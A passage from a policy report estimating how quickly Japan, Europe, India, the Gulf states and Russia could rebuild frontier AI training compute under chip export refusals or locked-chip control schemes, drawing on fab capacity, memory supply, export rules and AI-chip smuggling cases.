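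Rapidus's official target for mass production is still March 2028, according to Schilling's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung*. Bloomberg's sources think the company could succeed a few years late. That seems more likely than the official date, because SRAM is an early test and Rapidus still has to raise its yield. Samsung's 2 nm yield reportedly improved partly because bitcoin-mining companies ordered chips while the process was immature. Tom's Hardware reported in July that Rapidus was talking to more than 60 potential customers but had no committed volume order.

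A refused government would need much less from Rapidus than a commercial customer would. Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month, which would be enough to meet the benchmark with H100-sized processors in under three weeks at a 60% yield, or about four months at 10%. The state also has unusual control over the company. It can veto major decisions and, if performance deteriorates, convert its shares into a stake of roughly 60%. But public support totals about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion), well short of the ¥5 trillion Rapidus is thought to need for stable production.

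TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, is less advanced but already operating. It makes chips on processes from 28 to 12 nm, and 12 nm is good enough for a large but practical training cluster. Japan also has a suitable starting design in MN-Core, a training accelerator that the Tokyo company Preferred Networks built on TSMC's 12 nm process. Each package holds four large chips and performs 524 trillion 16-bit operations per second at about 500 watts. Meeting the fixed benchmark would take 276,000 packages, made from about 27,000 wafers at a 60% yield, and roughly 280 megawatts.

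If the Kumamoto fab used 10,000 wafers a month for MN-Core, it would start the whole batch in less than three months. However, Preferred Networks designed the chip around 2020 for much smaller models, so it would probably run well below 40% utilisation on a frontier model. Engineers would also have to set up the design at Kumamoto and add a better network. TSMC could also withdraw its staff. A second Kumamoto fab, which should begin making 3 nm chips around 2028, would be a much better option if Taiwan didn't object.

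Japan's HBM belongs to an American company, Micron, which bought Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, after it went bankrupt in 2012. Micron now produces advanced memory at Elpida's old plant in Hiroshima and plans to ship HBM from a new building there around 2028. Packaging is also at an early stage, though *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026) reports that Rapidus is adding it near its fab.

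A full cut-off would hurt Japan's older processes less than anyone else's, because Japan already makes most of the tools and materials they need, including Nikon's immersion DUV machines. Japan could plausibly keep a 12 nm fab running indefinitely, although replacing ASML's machines with Nikon's would disrupt production for a year or more. It would not have this protection at 2 nm, because Rapidus depends on ASML for all its EUV machines. TrendForce cites plans for ten of them.

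Japan could rebuild in 3 to 12 months if sellers were willing and it refilled existing data centres. If sellers refused at the end of 2026, it would need two to four years, probably with 12 nm chips. By the early 2030s, rebuilding without those sellers could take one to three years, depending on Rapidus and the Kumamoto and Hiroshima fabs.

### Europe

Europe supplies essential equipment and research for advanced chips but makes hardly any of the chips itself. ASML assembles EUV machines in the Netherlands, Zeiss polishes their mirrors in Germany, and imec, a research institute in Belgium, helps chipmakers develop new processes years before they reach production. Imec's pilot line has very advanced equipment and can prove that a process works, but it isn't set up to make thousands of good wafers of one product.

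Europe's only high-volume EUV fab is Intel's Fab 34 in Leixlip, Ireland, which started production in 2023 and makes server processors with technology roughly comparable to TSMC's 4 and 5 nm generations. If the Irish government took control of it, a few weeks of output could supply the processors for the fixed benchmark. But Ireland would need Intel's engineers and process data, and Intel, which the US government partly owns, would be unlikely to help without Washington's approval.

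TSMC is also building a fab in Dresden with three European companies. It should start production in late 2027 and will make chips at 12 to 28 nm. That could eventually give Germany the same option Japan has of using older types of chips.

Memory is a bigger gap. Europe has had no large DRAM maker since Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009. It therefore lacks ordinary memory as well as HBM, so it couldn't use low-power memory instead, as the US could, unless it had a stockpile.

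Graphcore, a British company that Japan's SoftBank bought in 2024, built a 7 nm training chip that avoids the problem by using about 900 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. It performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so reaching the benchmark would take about 578,000 chips, which together would have 520 terabytes of SRAM. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per model parameter, or 32 terabytes for a model with two trillion parameters. The chips' combined memory would therefore be large enough, but they would spend a lot of time passing data to one another.

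TSMC made Graphcore's chip, so engineers would have to redo the design for Intel's Irish process. Nobody has trained a frontier model on a chip like Graphcore's. Newer European designers, such as France's VSORA and the Netherlands' Axelera, focus on running finished models and also rely on Asian fabs. Europe would need three to four years to produce a new version of Graphcore's chip, and another one or two years to make enough chips and get the cluster working.

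Europe could refill its existing data centres in 3 to 12 months if sellers were willing. If they refused at the end of 2026, it would need 4 to 6 years. Under a full cut-off, it would need more than 6 years and might not succeed at all.

The Netherlands could not rebuild frontier AI compute alone. It has no advanced fab, and ASML needs its German and American partners to finish an EUV machine. Even if ASML kept a few completed machines, the Dutch would need a decade or more to build the rest of the industry.

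A partner's retaliation can do damage quickly. In September 2025, for example, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips. Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China, and Beijing blocked their export within days. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November.

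### How the four compare

The table gives rough estimates of how long each state would take to reach the fixed benchmark, assuming that companies located there cooperate and that no government has stockpiled chips or memory.

| | Willing sellers | Refused sales, end of 2026 | Refused sales, early 2030s | Full cut-off, end of 2026 | Full cut-off, early 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 18 months, if the first batch works | 6 to 18 months, if the first batch works |
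| South Korea | 3 to 12 months | 9 months to 2 years | 6 to 15 months | 9 months to 2 years, if the first batch works | 6 to 18 months, if the first batch works |
| Japan | 3 to 12 months | 2 to 4 years | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Europe | 3 to 12 months | 4 to 6 years | 3 to 5 years | More than 6 years, if at all | More than 5 years, if at all |

The estimates for Taiwan and Europe depend most on the assumption about companies, because Taiwan would have to seize Nvidia's property and Europe would have to run Intel's fab. South Korea's estimate involves mostly Korean companies, so it is probably the most reliable of the four.

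On the moving benchmark, only Taiwan and South Korea have much chance without willing sellers. Taiwan could package enough H100s in about two weeks to match Colossus 2, but it would need roughly 170,000 wafers of memory from Micron's plant and 5% of Taiwan's electricity. South Korea has the memory, but packaging the chips would take several years at Samsung's assumed capacity unless that capacity expanded greatly. In a full cut-off, none of the four could keep up with the largest clusters for long.

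### Would their governments risk it?

The United States has stopped allies from building dangerous technology before. In the mid-1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988 under similar pressure. Both governments believed they were in real danger but decided they needed American protection more than nuclear weapons.

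France, by contrast, tried to build its own computer industry after Washington blocked the sale of powerful American computers to its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1960s. It launched a state programme, the Plan Calcul, in 1966. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but its computer companies never caught up with IBM. France already had nuclear weapons and was leaving NATO's military command, so it could risk a dispute with Washington far more easily than Taiwan could today.

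The United States also has more direct ways to apply pressure. It can restrict foreign products that contain American technology or are made with it, and nearly every advanced fab uses that technology. In 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse after American lobbying. In 2025 Washington withdrew standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American tools into their Chinese fabs, then replaced it with annual licences. CSET notes that countries relying on foreign companies for AI can lose access when political relations change.

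These states do have leverage, though. Chatham House describes ASML as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands and TSMC as a strategic asset for Taiwan. It recommends that middle-sized powers concentrate on one or two steps where they can become indispensable. South Korea may have even more leverage. If it stopped selling HBM, most of the world's accelerator production would run out of memory within weeks or months, while South Korea's own fabs could probably keep running somewhat longer without American servicing.

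But South Korea couldn't use this leverage against the United States without endangering the alliance that protects it from North Korea, and Taiwan would be even more exposed. Using leverage also weakens it, as when Korean companies responded to Japan's 2019 restrictions by investing in domestic chemicals and new suppliers. Taiwan's leverage is already declining, since TSMC expects about 30% of its 2 nm and newer capacity to be abroad within five years, according to UDN's *台積：長期毛利率56%有信心* (2026).

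A chokepoint is more useful for bargaining than for rebuilding. A government that controls one could offer continued supplies in return for a licence, a key of its own or a promise that sellers will remain willing to sell to it. Such a deal would save it far more time than a domestic chip programme. The keyholders might still refuse, but doing so would damage their own chip production.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the United States supports the refusal. If it does, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would probably not try openly, even though Taiwan and South Korea could finish within two years. They might prepare quietly, because a stock of HBM and a spare set of masks cost little and look like ordinary industrial reserves. If Washington stayed neutral or wanted to escape control itself, most of the pressure not to try would disappear. Europe would risk less than Taiwan by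 defying Washington, but it is much further from being able to rebuild frontier compute.

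## Could India or the Gulf states buy or build their way in?

India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can all afford the fixed benchmark, but none of them has a fab that can make even 28 nm chips. They buy their AI chips abroad, mostly American designs made in Taiwan. If they were refused chips, the length of the delay would depend mostly on who would still sell to them. India is also trying to make its own chips, which gives it a second but much slower option.

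### India's first large fab

Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial fab in Dholera, Gujarat, for about $10.7 billion. Its partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, supplies the manufacturing processes. Tata had named 28 nm as its starting point and aimed to begin commercial production by the end of 2026. Mint's *Tata Electronics resorts to older tech to launch its chip foray* reports that the fab will instead start mostly with 90 nm chips, and that India's technology minister now expects production in mid-2028. Tata says it always meant to begin with 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later, but it is unclear when the 28 nm line will open. At the SEMICON India 2026 trade fair, Tata announced partnerships to speed up the work, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

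The fab's process node matters far more than its size. Singh's *Not cutting-edge, but can Tata's chip fab reduce India's import bill?* gives a planned capacity of up to 50,000 wafers a month for the Tata fab at Dholera. A 28 nm accelerator modelled on Google's early TPUs would need about 52,000 wafers for the fixed benchmark, or roughly one month of Dholera's full output. A frontier training cluster isn't feasible at 90 nm, so Dholera is of no use to a government that has been refused permission until the 28 nm line works, probably not before 2029 or 2030.

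India would also need memory chips, which it doesn't make. If each of the 2.4 million accelerators used 12 ordinary graphics memory chips, as Nvidia's M40 did, the cluster would need about 29 million memory chips. Micron's plant at Sanand, also in Gujarat, only packages and tests memory chips that Micron makes elsewhere.

In July 2026 India's government approved another ₹1.28 trillion (roughly $14 billion) for chip design, equipment and suppliers. That is about half the price of one of TSMC's advanced fabs in Arizona.

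### Why designers are not enough

India has around 125,000 chip designers, by a commonly quoted estimate. Most work in cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad for foreign companies, including Intel, Qualcomm, AMD and Nvidia. They write design code, check it for errors and lay out circuits. Many teams work on only one part of a chip whose overall design is planned in the United States. But these engineers could probably design a decent accelerator if the government hired enough of them.

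Engineers could not finish a chip design without a fab's help. A fab gives its customers a design kit, a set of files that contains its layout rules and describes the electrical behaviour of its transistors. Engineers need those files to turn code into a layout, and a fab that won't make the chip has no reason to share them.

Indian processors show how much depends on access to advanced fabs. In 2018 Intel made one version of Shakti, a processor family designed at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, in the United States on a 22 nm process. The Indian government's own small fab made another version at 180 nm. The same team designed both, but the Indian fab was several generations behind Intel's. C-DAC, a government research centre, designed a server processor called AUM for TSMC's 5 nm process. No fab in India could make it, so India would have no domestic substitute if Taiwan sided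 with the keyholders.

The United States already uses fabs to control designers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires fabs and packaging companies anywhere in the world to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips, unless an "approved" or "authorized" company designed them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), only companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries can qualify as authorized. India has belonged to one of these groups since 2018, but Saudi Arabia doesn't belong to any. Keyholders could easily adapt this rule by allowing fabs to make an advanced AI chip only if the design includes a lock.

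### The chips already in India

The Indian government runs a shared pool of AI chips for researchers and start-ups. By the end of 2025 the pool had about 38,000 chips, including at least 12,896 H100s. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the users' bills. Even if every chip matched an H100, the total would be about a quarter of the fixed benchmark. The chips are also spread across data centres belonging to more than a dozen companies.

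The planned private sites are much larger. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion investment over five years, centred on a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, plans a site of several gigawatts at Jamnagar. A one-gigawatt site with chips like those at Meta's Aiken site could hold nearly six times the fixed benchmark. Reliance's site would be easier for the government to refill after a refusal than Google's, because an Indian company would already employ its operators.

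### Campuses in the Gulf

The largest project in the Gulf is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), everything after the first phase is still only planned. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, controls G42, so the government could probably direct the company easily.

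The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due to start running in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company who says work never stopped and this part is almost finished. The National, however, called the progress unclear in late October. Once full, the 200 MW could hold about 1.2 times the fixed benchmark.

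War has already damaged data centres in the region. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks hit two Amazon sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September that the government would probably split the rest of the 5 GW campus among several sites and was also considering air defences and underground buildings. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities could become targets if the fighting resumed.

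Splitting the campus would make the largest training runs less efficient but would hardly affect the fixed benchmark, which a single site of about 200 MW could meet. A cluster like Colossus 2 needs about 1.6 GW, which would be harder to put in one place or to defend.

Saudi Arabia's projects belong mostly to Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's main sovereign fund and chaired by the crown prince. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes two of them. Amazon will run the cloud systems in an "AI Zone" that it is building with Humain for more than $5 billion. Humain will run a separate set of data centres itself, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a planned 500 MW site. Those chips would use about 50 MW, so most of the site's capacity would be unused until more arrived.

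### How many chips have arrived?

Governments and companies have announced far more chips than they have confirmed delivering. The table converts the main figures to H100-equivalents, using the ratio at Aiken of about 2.5 H100s per chip of this generation.

| Chips | Status | H100-equivalents | Share of the fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in the Emirates, equal to 21,500 A100s | Delivered by late 2025 | 6,800 | 5% |
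| Further Microsoft chips, equal to 60,400 A100s | Licensed in September 2025 | 19,000 | 13% |
| G42, up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed in November 2025 | 89,000 | 61% |
| Humain, up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed in November 2025 | 89,000 | 61% |
| Stargate UAE, about 100,000 GB300s | Planned | 253,000 | 174% |
| All buyers in the Emirates, up to 500,000 a year | Preliminary agreement, 2025 | 1.27 million a year | 870% |

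In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived, but Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) gives no number. The number of chips Humain has received is also unclear. Some Emirati purchases never reach the Gulf. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, plans to install up to 16,000 Nvidia chips in the United States but only 28 racks at home, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). At 72 chips per rack, the racks at home would hold about 2,000 chips. The chips in the United States would not help the Emirates if Washington were among the keyholders.

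### Who runs them, and on what terms

American companies would run most of the chips in the Emirates. Chavez reports that under the preliminary agreement, about 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year would go to American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle, and 100,000 to G42. The licence terms are expected to ban Chinese technology and staff, require records of how the chips are used, and let American officials inspect the sites. In return for the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

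The strictest known terms are in a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, made when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. G42 must check its customers and turn away Chinese ones. Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's buildings and can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 breaks the agreement. In October 2025, Chavez found no comparable public agreement for Stargate UAE or either Humain project.

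All these terms work only while the Gulf states want more chips. An Emirati government that no longer wanted more could expel the inspectors and seize Microsoft's machines. It would lose the company's engineers and future deliveries, but the chips would keep working. With a lock, they could no longer run large jobs once their licences expired.

### What American rules allow

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped chip sales by country. According to the law firm Steptoe, the framework divided the world into three groups. Close allies were largely exempt, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. India and the Gulf states were in the middle group, where a country could buy up to 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with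 Washington. Orders of up to 1,700 per buyer didn't count towards this limit.

A company from the middle group could apply for a higher limit, which rose to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. This limit was meant to keep such companies at least a year behind the frontier. The 50,000 limit is about a third of the fixed benchmark, and even the doubled limit falls short of it. The company limit for 2027 is more than twice the fixed benchmark but only about a fifth of Colossus 2. The framework would therefore have let an approved company exceed the fixed benchmark while keeping it below the moving one.

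The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and made separate deals before formally withdrawing it in November 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that since July 2026 the Emirati government, G42 and several American companies operating in the Emirates have no longer needed licences for AI chips. Saudi Arabia did not get this exemption.

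The November rule is now the main one. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says it aims to stop restricted countries from renting American chips abroad. For the three states here, it has different effects:

- India needs no licence for most purchases, because it is not on the list of countries that require one. 
- The Emirates needs a licence unless everyone involved in the sale has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight.
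- Saudi Arabia needs a licence, because it belongs to one of the country groups for which the rule restores earlier requirements, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Any data centre in the world also needs its suppliers to have a licence if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The rule measures this with a number called total processing performance:

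TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million therefore equals about 758 H100s, or half a percent of the fixed benchmark. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

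These rules restrict who buys and uses the chips, so they don't amount to distributed compute control. But permission can change quickly. The Emirates went from a planned cap to a special exemption in 18 months, and a later administration could reverse that just as fast. Senator Elizabeth Warren has already attacked the exemption because of G42's past links to China and the business ties between its owner and President Trump's family.

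### Money buys locked chips

If all the major chipmakers joined a distributed control arrangement, the 100,000 GB300s planned for Stargate UAE would arrive locked. Abu Dhabi could buy ten times as many and still be unable to start a frontier training run without the keyholders' approval. Offering Nvidia more money for unlocked chips wouldn't help, because Nvidia would be risking its whole business for one customer, and its manufacturer, TSMC, would have to cooperate.

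Wealth becomes useful again if even one capable producer sells unlocked chips. South Korea is one candidate, and the investment arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, put money into the South Korean chip designer Rebellions in 2024. But South Korea's packaging capacity is small, and its government would hesitate to defy Washington for a customer in the Gulf, so China is the more likely seller.

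### Would China sell?

China has exported very few AI accelerators, as far as outsiders can tell. Bloomberg reported that Huawei offered a few thousand older Ascends in 2025 to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but found no completed deals. A few thousand Ascends would be about 1% of what the benchmark requires.

According to Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs*, American officials expected exports to stay low because they assumed SMIC would be too busy supplying Chinese customers. Rhodium Group doubted that this would last, because SMIC could keep increasing its output as long as its foreign machines worked.

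So far the officials seem to have been right. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions* reports that by January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200s, at around $27,000 each. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so those orders came to more than twice the compute Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. Companies may have ordered more than they needed because they feared a shortage, and some want Nvidia's chips for the software. But Ascend prices rose 20 to 50% in the summer of 2026, which also suggests that Huawei has no surplus.

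The Chinese government could still export some AI chips. The fixed benchmark cluster would take nearly a third of what Huawei can make in a year without foreign memory, and giving up that much would hurt Chinese AI companies. But if that output doubled every year, Huawei would make about 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and one benchmark cluster would take less than four weeks of production. China might then sell a cluster to gain influence in the Gulf, much as it has sold telecom networks there.

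A buyer would need more money and power for Huawei chips than for American ones. At the cost and efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, a benchmark cluster would cost about $14 billion and draw roughly 460 MW. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could not power it, but the full gigawatt could. The buyer would also depend on Huawei for software and repairs, and have to trust that the chips contained no hidden Chinese lock.

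Washington would try to prevent such a sale. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, and its Gulf agreements already exclude Chinese technology. This threat is weaker against a state that Washington has already refused, but the Emirates would still want its locked chips for smaller jobs, and it relies on American air defences against Iran. India is even less likely to buy from China. Indian and Chinese troops fought a deadly clash on their border in 2020, and India has since kept Huawei out of its 5G networks.

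None of this would work if China were a keyholder and kept to the agreement, because Huawei's Ascend chips would then have locks too. If the arrangement left China out, China could supply any rich state by the late 2020s.

### How long each state would need

The table gives rough estimates for the fixed benchmark, assuming the state has no stock of unlocked chips. In the second column, only China sells unlocked accelerators and its government has approved the sale.

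| | Nvidia or others sell | Only China sells | Refused sales, end of 2026 | Refused sales, early 2030s | Full cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 years | More than 10 years | 4 to 7 years, for a slower cluster | More than 10 years |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years | More than 10 years | More than 10 years | More than 10 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 years | More than 10 years | More than 10 years | More than 10 years |

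If a seller were willing, the Emirates would be fastest because they should soon have a suitable building with power. Saudi Arabia and India might have to wait for one. India could shorten its wait by taking over a site that a private company had nearly finished.

How long India would have to wait after being refused sales depends on when the refusal comes. If it came at the end of 2026, most of the machines for the Dholera fab would probably not have arrived, so the fab would remain a shell. If it came in the early 2030s, the fab could have a working 28 nm line. Engineers would then need at least 18 months to design an accelerator and several more years to get hundreds of thousands of slow chips to train one model together. Even then, a cluster of about 640,000 chips would take a year to complete the training run, so it would not strictly meet the fixed benchmark.

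A full cut-off would probably end this attempt as well. The production batch is small, at about 14,000 wafers, but the fab's photoresist would expire before engineers finished the design. India could finish only if the design were ready before the cut-off.

The Gulf states have no fab for engineers to adapt. They could pay a foreign company to build one while sellers are still willing, and press reports in 2024 described early talks with TSMC and Samsung about fabs in the Emirates. A new fab would take at least five years and rely on foreign staff, who could leave after a refusal.

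The moving benchmark is currently Colossus 2, and matching it would take about 580,000 B300-class chips, slightly more than the preliminary US–UAE agreement would allow in a full year. The Emirates could do that in two to three years if sellers delivered all the chips and the site had enough power. At the recent pace, the largest cluster would have grown at least tenfold by then.

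## What could Russia and other sanctioned states obtain through smuggling?

India and the Gulf states can buy AI chips openly as long as Washington allows it. Russia, Iran and North Korea can't legally buy American AI chips, so they depend on smugglers or on China. Most of what outsiders know about chip smuggling concerns shipments to China, which have probably totaled several times the fixed benchmark.

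### How many chips reach China

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled AI chips into China that year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), by the same researchers, estimates the 2024 total at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling pathways using factors such as the number of sellers and each seller's yearly sales. They estimated these factors from press reports and combined the results. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though some of the listings were probably fake.

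A newer estimate of smuggling into China, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers 2024 and 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated how many chips left legitimate channels for China, which gave a median of 530,000, and how many smuggled chips were sold inside China, which gave 700,000. The two totals should match, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate channel and reach a buyer.

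A simplified version of the first calculation is:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China / share of smuggling that came to light

The known smuggling cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling came to light. Its total of 530,000 implies that about 130,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases reached China. Epoch AI considers any total plausible between about 165,000, if 80% of smuggling came to light, and 1.3 million, if only 10% did.

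| Estimate | Period | Median in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Median compared with the fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 0.7 times |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 3.1 times |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 4.5 times |

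The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used their range for sales per seller.

All these chips are unlocked. Less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median, gathered into one cluster, would be enough for the Chinese government to meet the fixed benchmark without making any chips. However, the chips are spread among many buyers, and even all 660,000 would be less than half of Colossus 2.

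### What prosecutors have alleged

Two of Epoch AI's known cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Epoch AI converts the alleged total to roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the fixed benchmark. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, but Epoch AI reads the indictment as suggesting that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three pleaded guilty in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that Super Micro's co-founder pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant.

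The other large case has not led to charges. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its estimate but allows that none of them may have gone to China.

Other prosecutions are much smaller:

| Case | Alleged amount | H100-equivalents | Outcome by late 2026 |
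|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | About 141,000 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | About 8,500 | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | About 1,800 reached China | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two others pleaded not guilty |
| Florida case | 400 A100s and some newer chips | About 130 for the A100s | Four people charged in November 2025 |

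The Earthmade figure is a rough calculation from one order in the case, for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). Some of the other servers held older A100s, so the true figure is probably lower.

Operation Gatekeeper shows how much an allegation can overstate deliveries. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips that the group exported or tried to export at $160 million. The man who pleaded guilty and his company paid only $53 million for chips, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal. In a separate case from March 2026, the Justice Department described a failed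 attempt to order 500 servers, which would probably have contained about 4,000 chips.

Sentences have been fairly short so far. In January 2026 a Chinese national pleaded guilty in Los Angeles over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", as Clough (2026) reports in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*. In June a court in the same district sentenced a Chinese national, probably the same person, to a year and a day. Other governments are also prosecuting smugglers. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of B300s to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

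### Russia's fabs and machines

Russia's most advanced commercial fab belongs to Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow. It makes chips down to 90 nm on 200 mm wafers, mostly for products such as bank cards and passports. Mikron has been trying to double its output to about 6,000 wafers a month.

That capacity wouldn't help much even if Russia had a good accelerator design. Transistors at 90 nm take up at least eight times as much area as at 28 nm. Reaching the benchmark would take 2.4 million TPU-like chips at 28 nm, so about 19 million at 90 nm, and no state could run that many as one machine. To make them, Mikron would need more than a million wafers, or about 15 years of its planned output.

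More advanced chipmaking processes require better lithography machines, and Russia's fabs rely on imported ones. In 2025 the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center and Planar, a toolmaker in Belarus, completed a domestic machine that can print features of 350 nm. Leading chipmakers reached that size around 1995. The next machine, for 130 nm, was due in 2026.

In 2022 the Russian government planned to produce 28 nm chips by 2030, which looks out of reach with domestic machines. The world's leading chipmakers took about 16 years to get from 350 nm to 28 nm. If Russia started from 350 nm in 2025 and moved at the same pace, it would reach 28 nm in about 2041. Like AI Futures Project's estimate for China, this one relies on a historical pace that may not apply. Russia could move faster by copying known solutions, but it has far fewer suppliers and customers than the leading chipmakers had.

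The Institute for Physics of Microstructures, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has a more ambitious plan. Its roadmap, published in 2025, skips immersion DUV and goes straight to EUV machines, with one for 40 nm chips by 2028, 28 nm by 2032 and below 10 nm by 2036. The machines would use light at 11.2 nm instead of ASML's 13.5 nm and generate it from xenon instead of tin, which would keep the mirrors cleaner. But no chipmaker uses that wavelength, so Russia would have to develop the mirrors and photoresist largely by itself. ASML needed 23 years and the help of the world's best suppliers to bring EUV into production, so a research institute without those suppliers is very unlikely to do it in about ten.

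Russia could instead import Chinese DUV machines once China has enough of them, but it would still have to find people to run them. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year, roughly a tenth of the workforce at IT companies, and that about 80% of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. Fab technicians, unlike programmers, can't work remotely. The figures are also weak evidence about chip engineers, who were few even before the war.

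### Russia's AI clusters and imports

Russia's largest publicly known AI clusters belong to the search company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber. Yandex's three supercomputers from 2021 hold about 3,800 A100s. Sber's two hold about 800 A100s and 1,200 of the older V100s. Together, the five machines have the computing power of about 1,600 H100s, or 1% of the fixed benchmark. Both companies have probably added chips since 2022 without announcing it.

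Russia's official target is also modest. Its AI strategy, updated in February 2024, aims to raise the country's supercomputing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) by 2030. The 2022 figure matches the combined speed of Russia's machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, so the target is probably measured that way too. On that list, Microsoft's Eagle reaches 0.56 exaflops with 14,400 H100s. At that rate, Russia would need about 26,000 H100s to meet its target, less than a fifth of the fixed benchmark.

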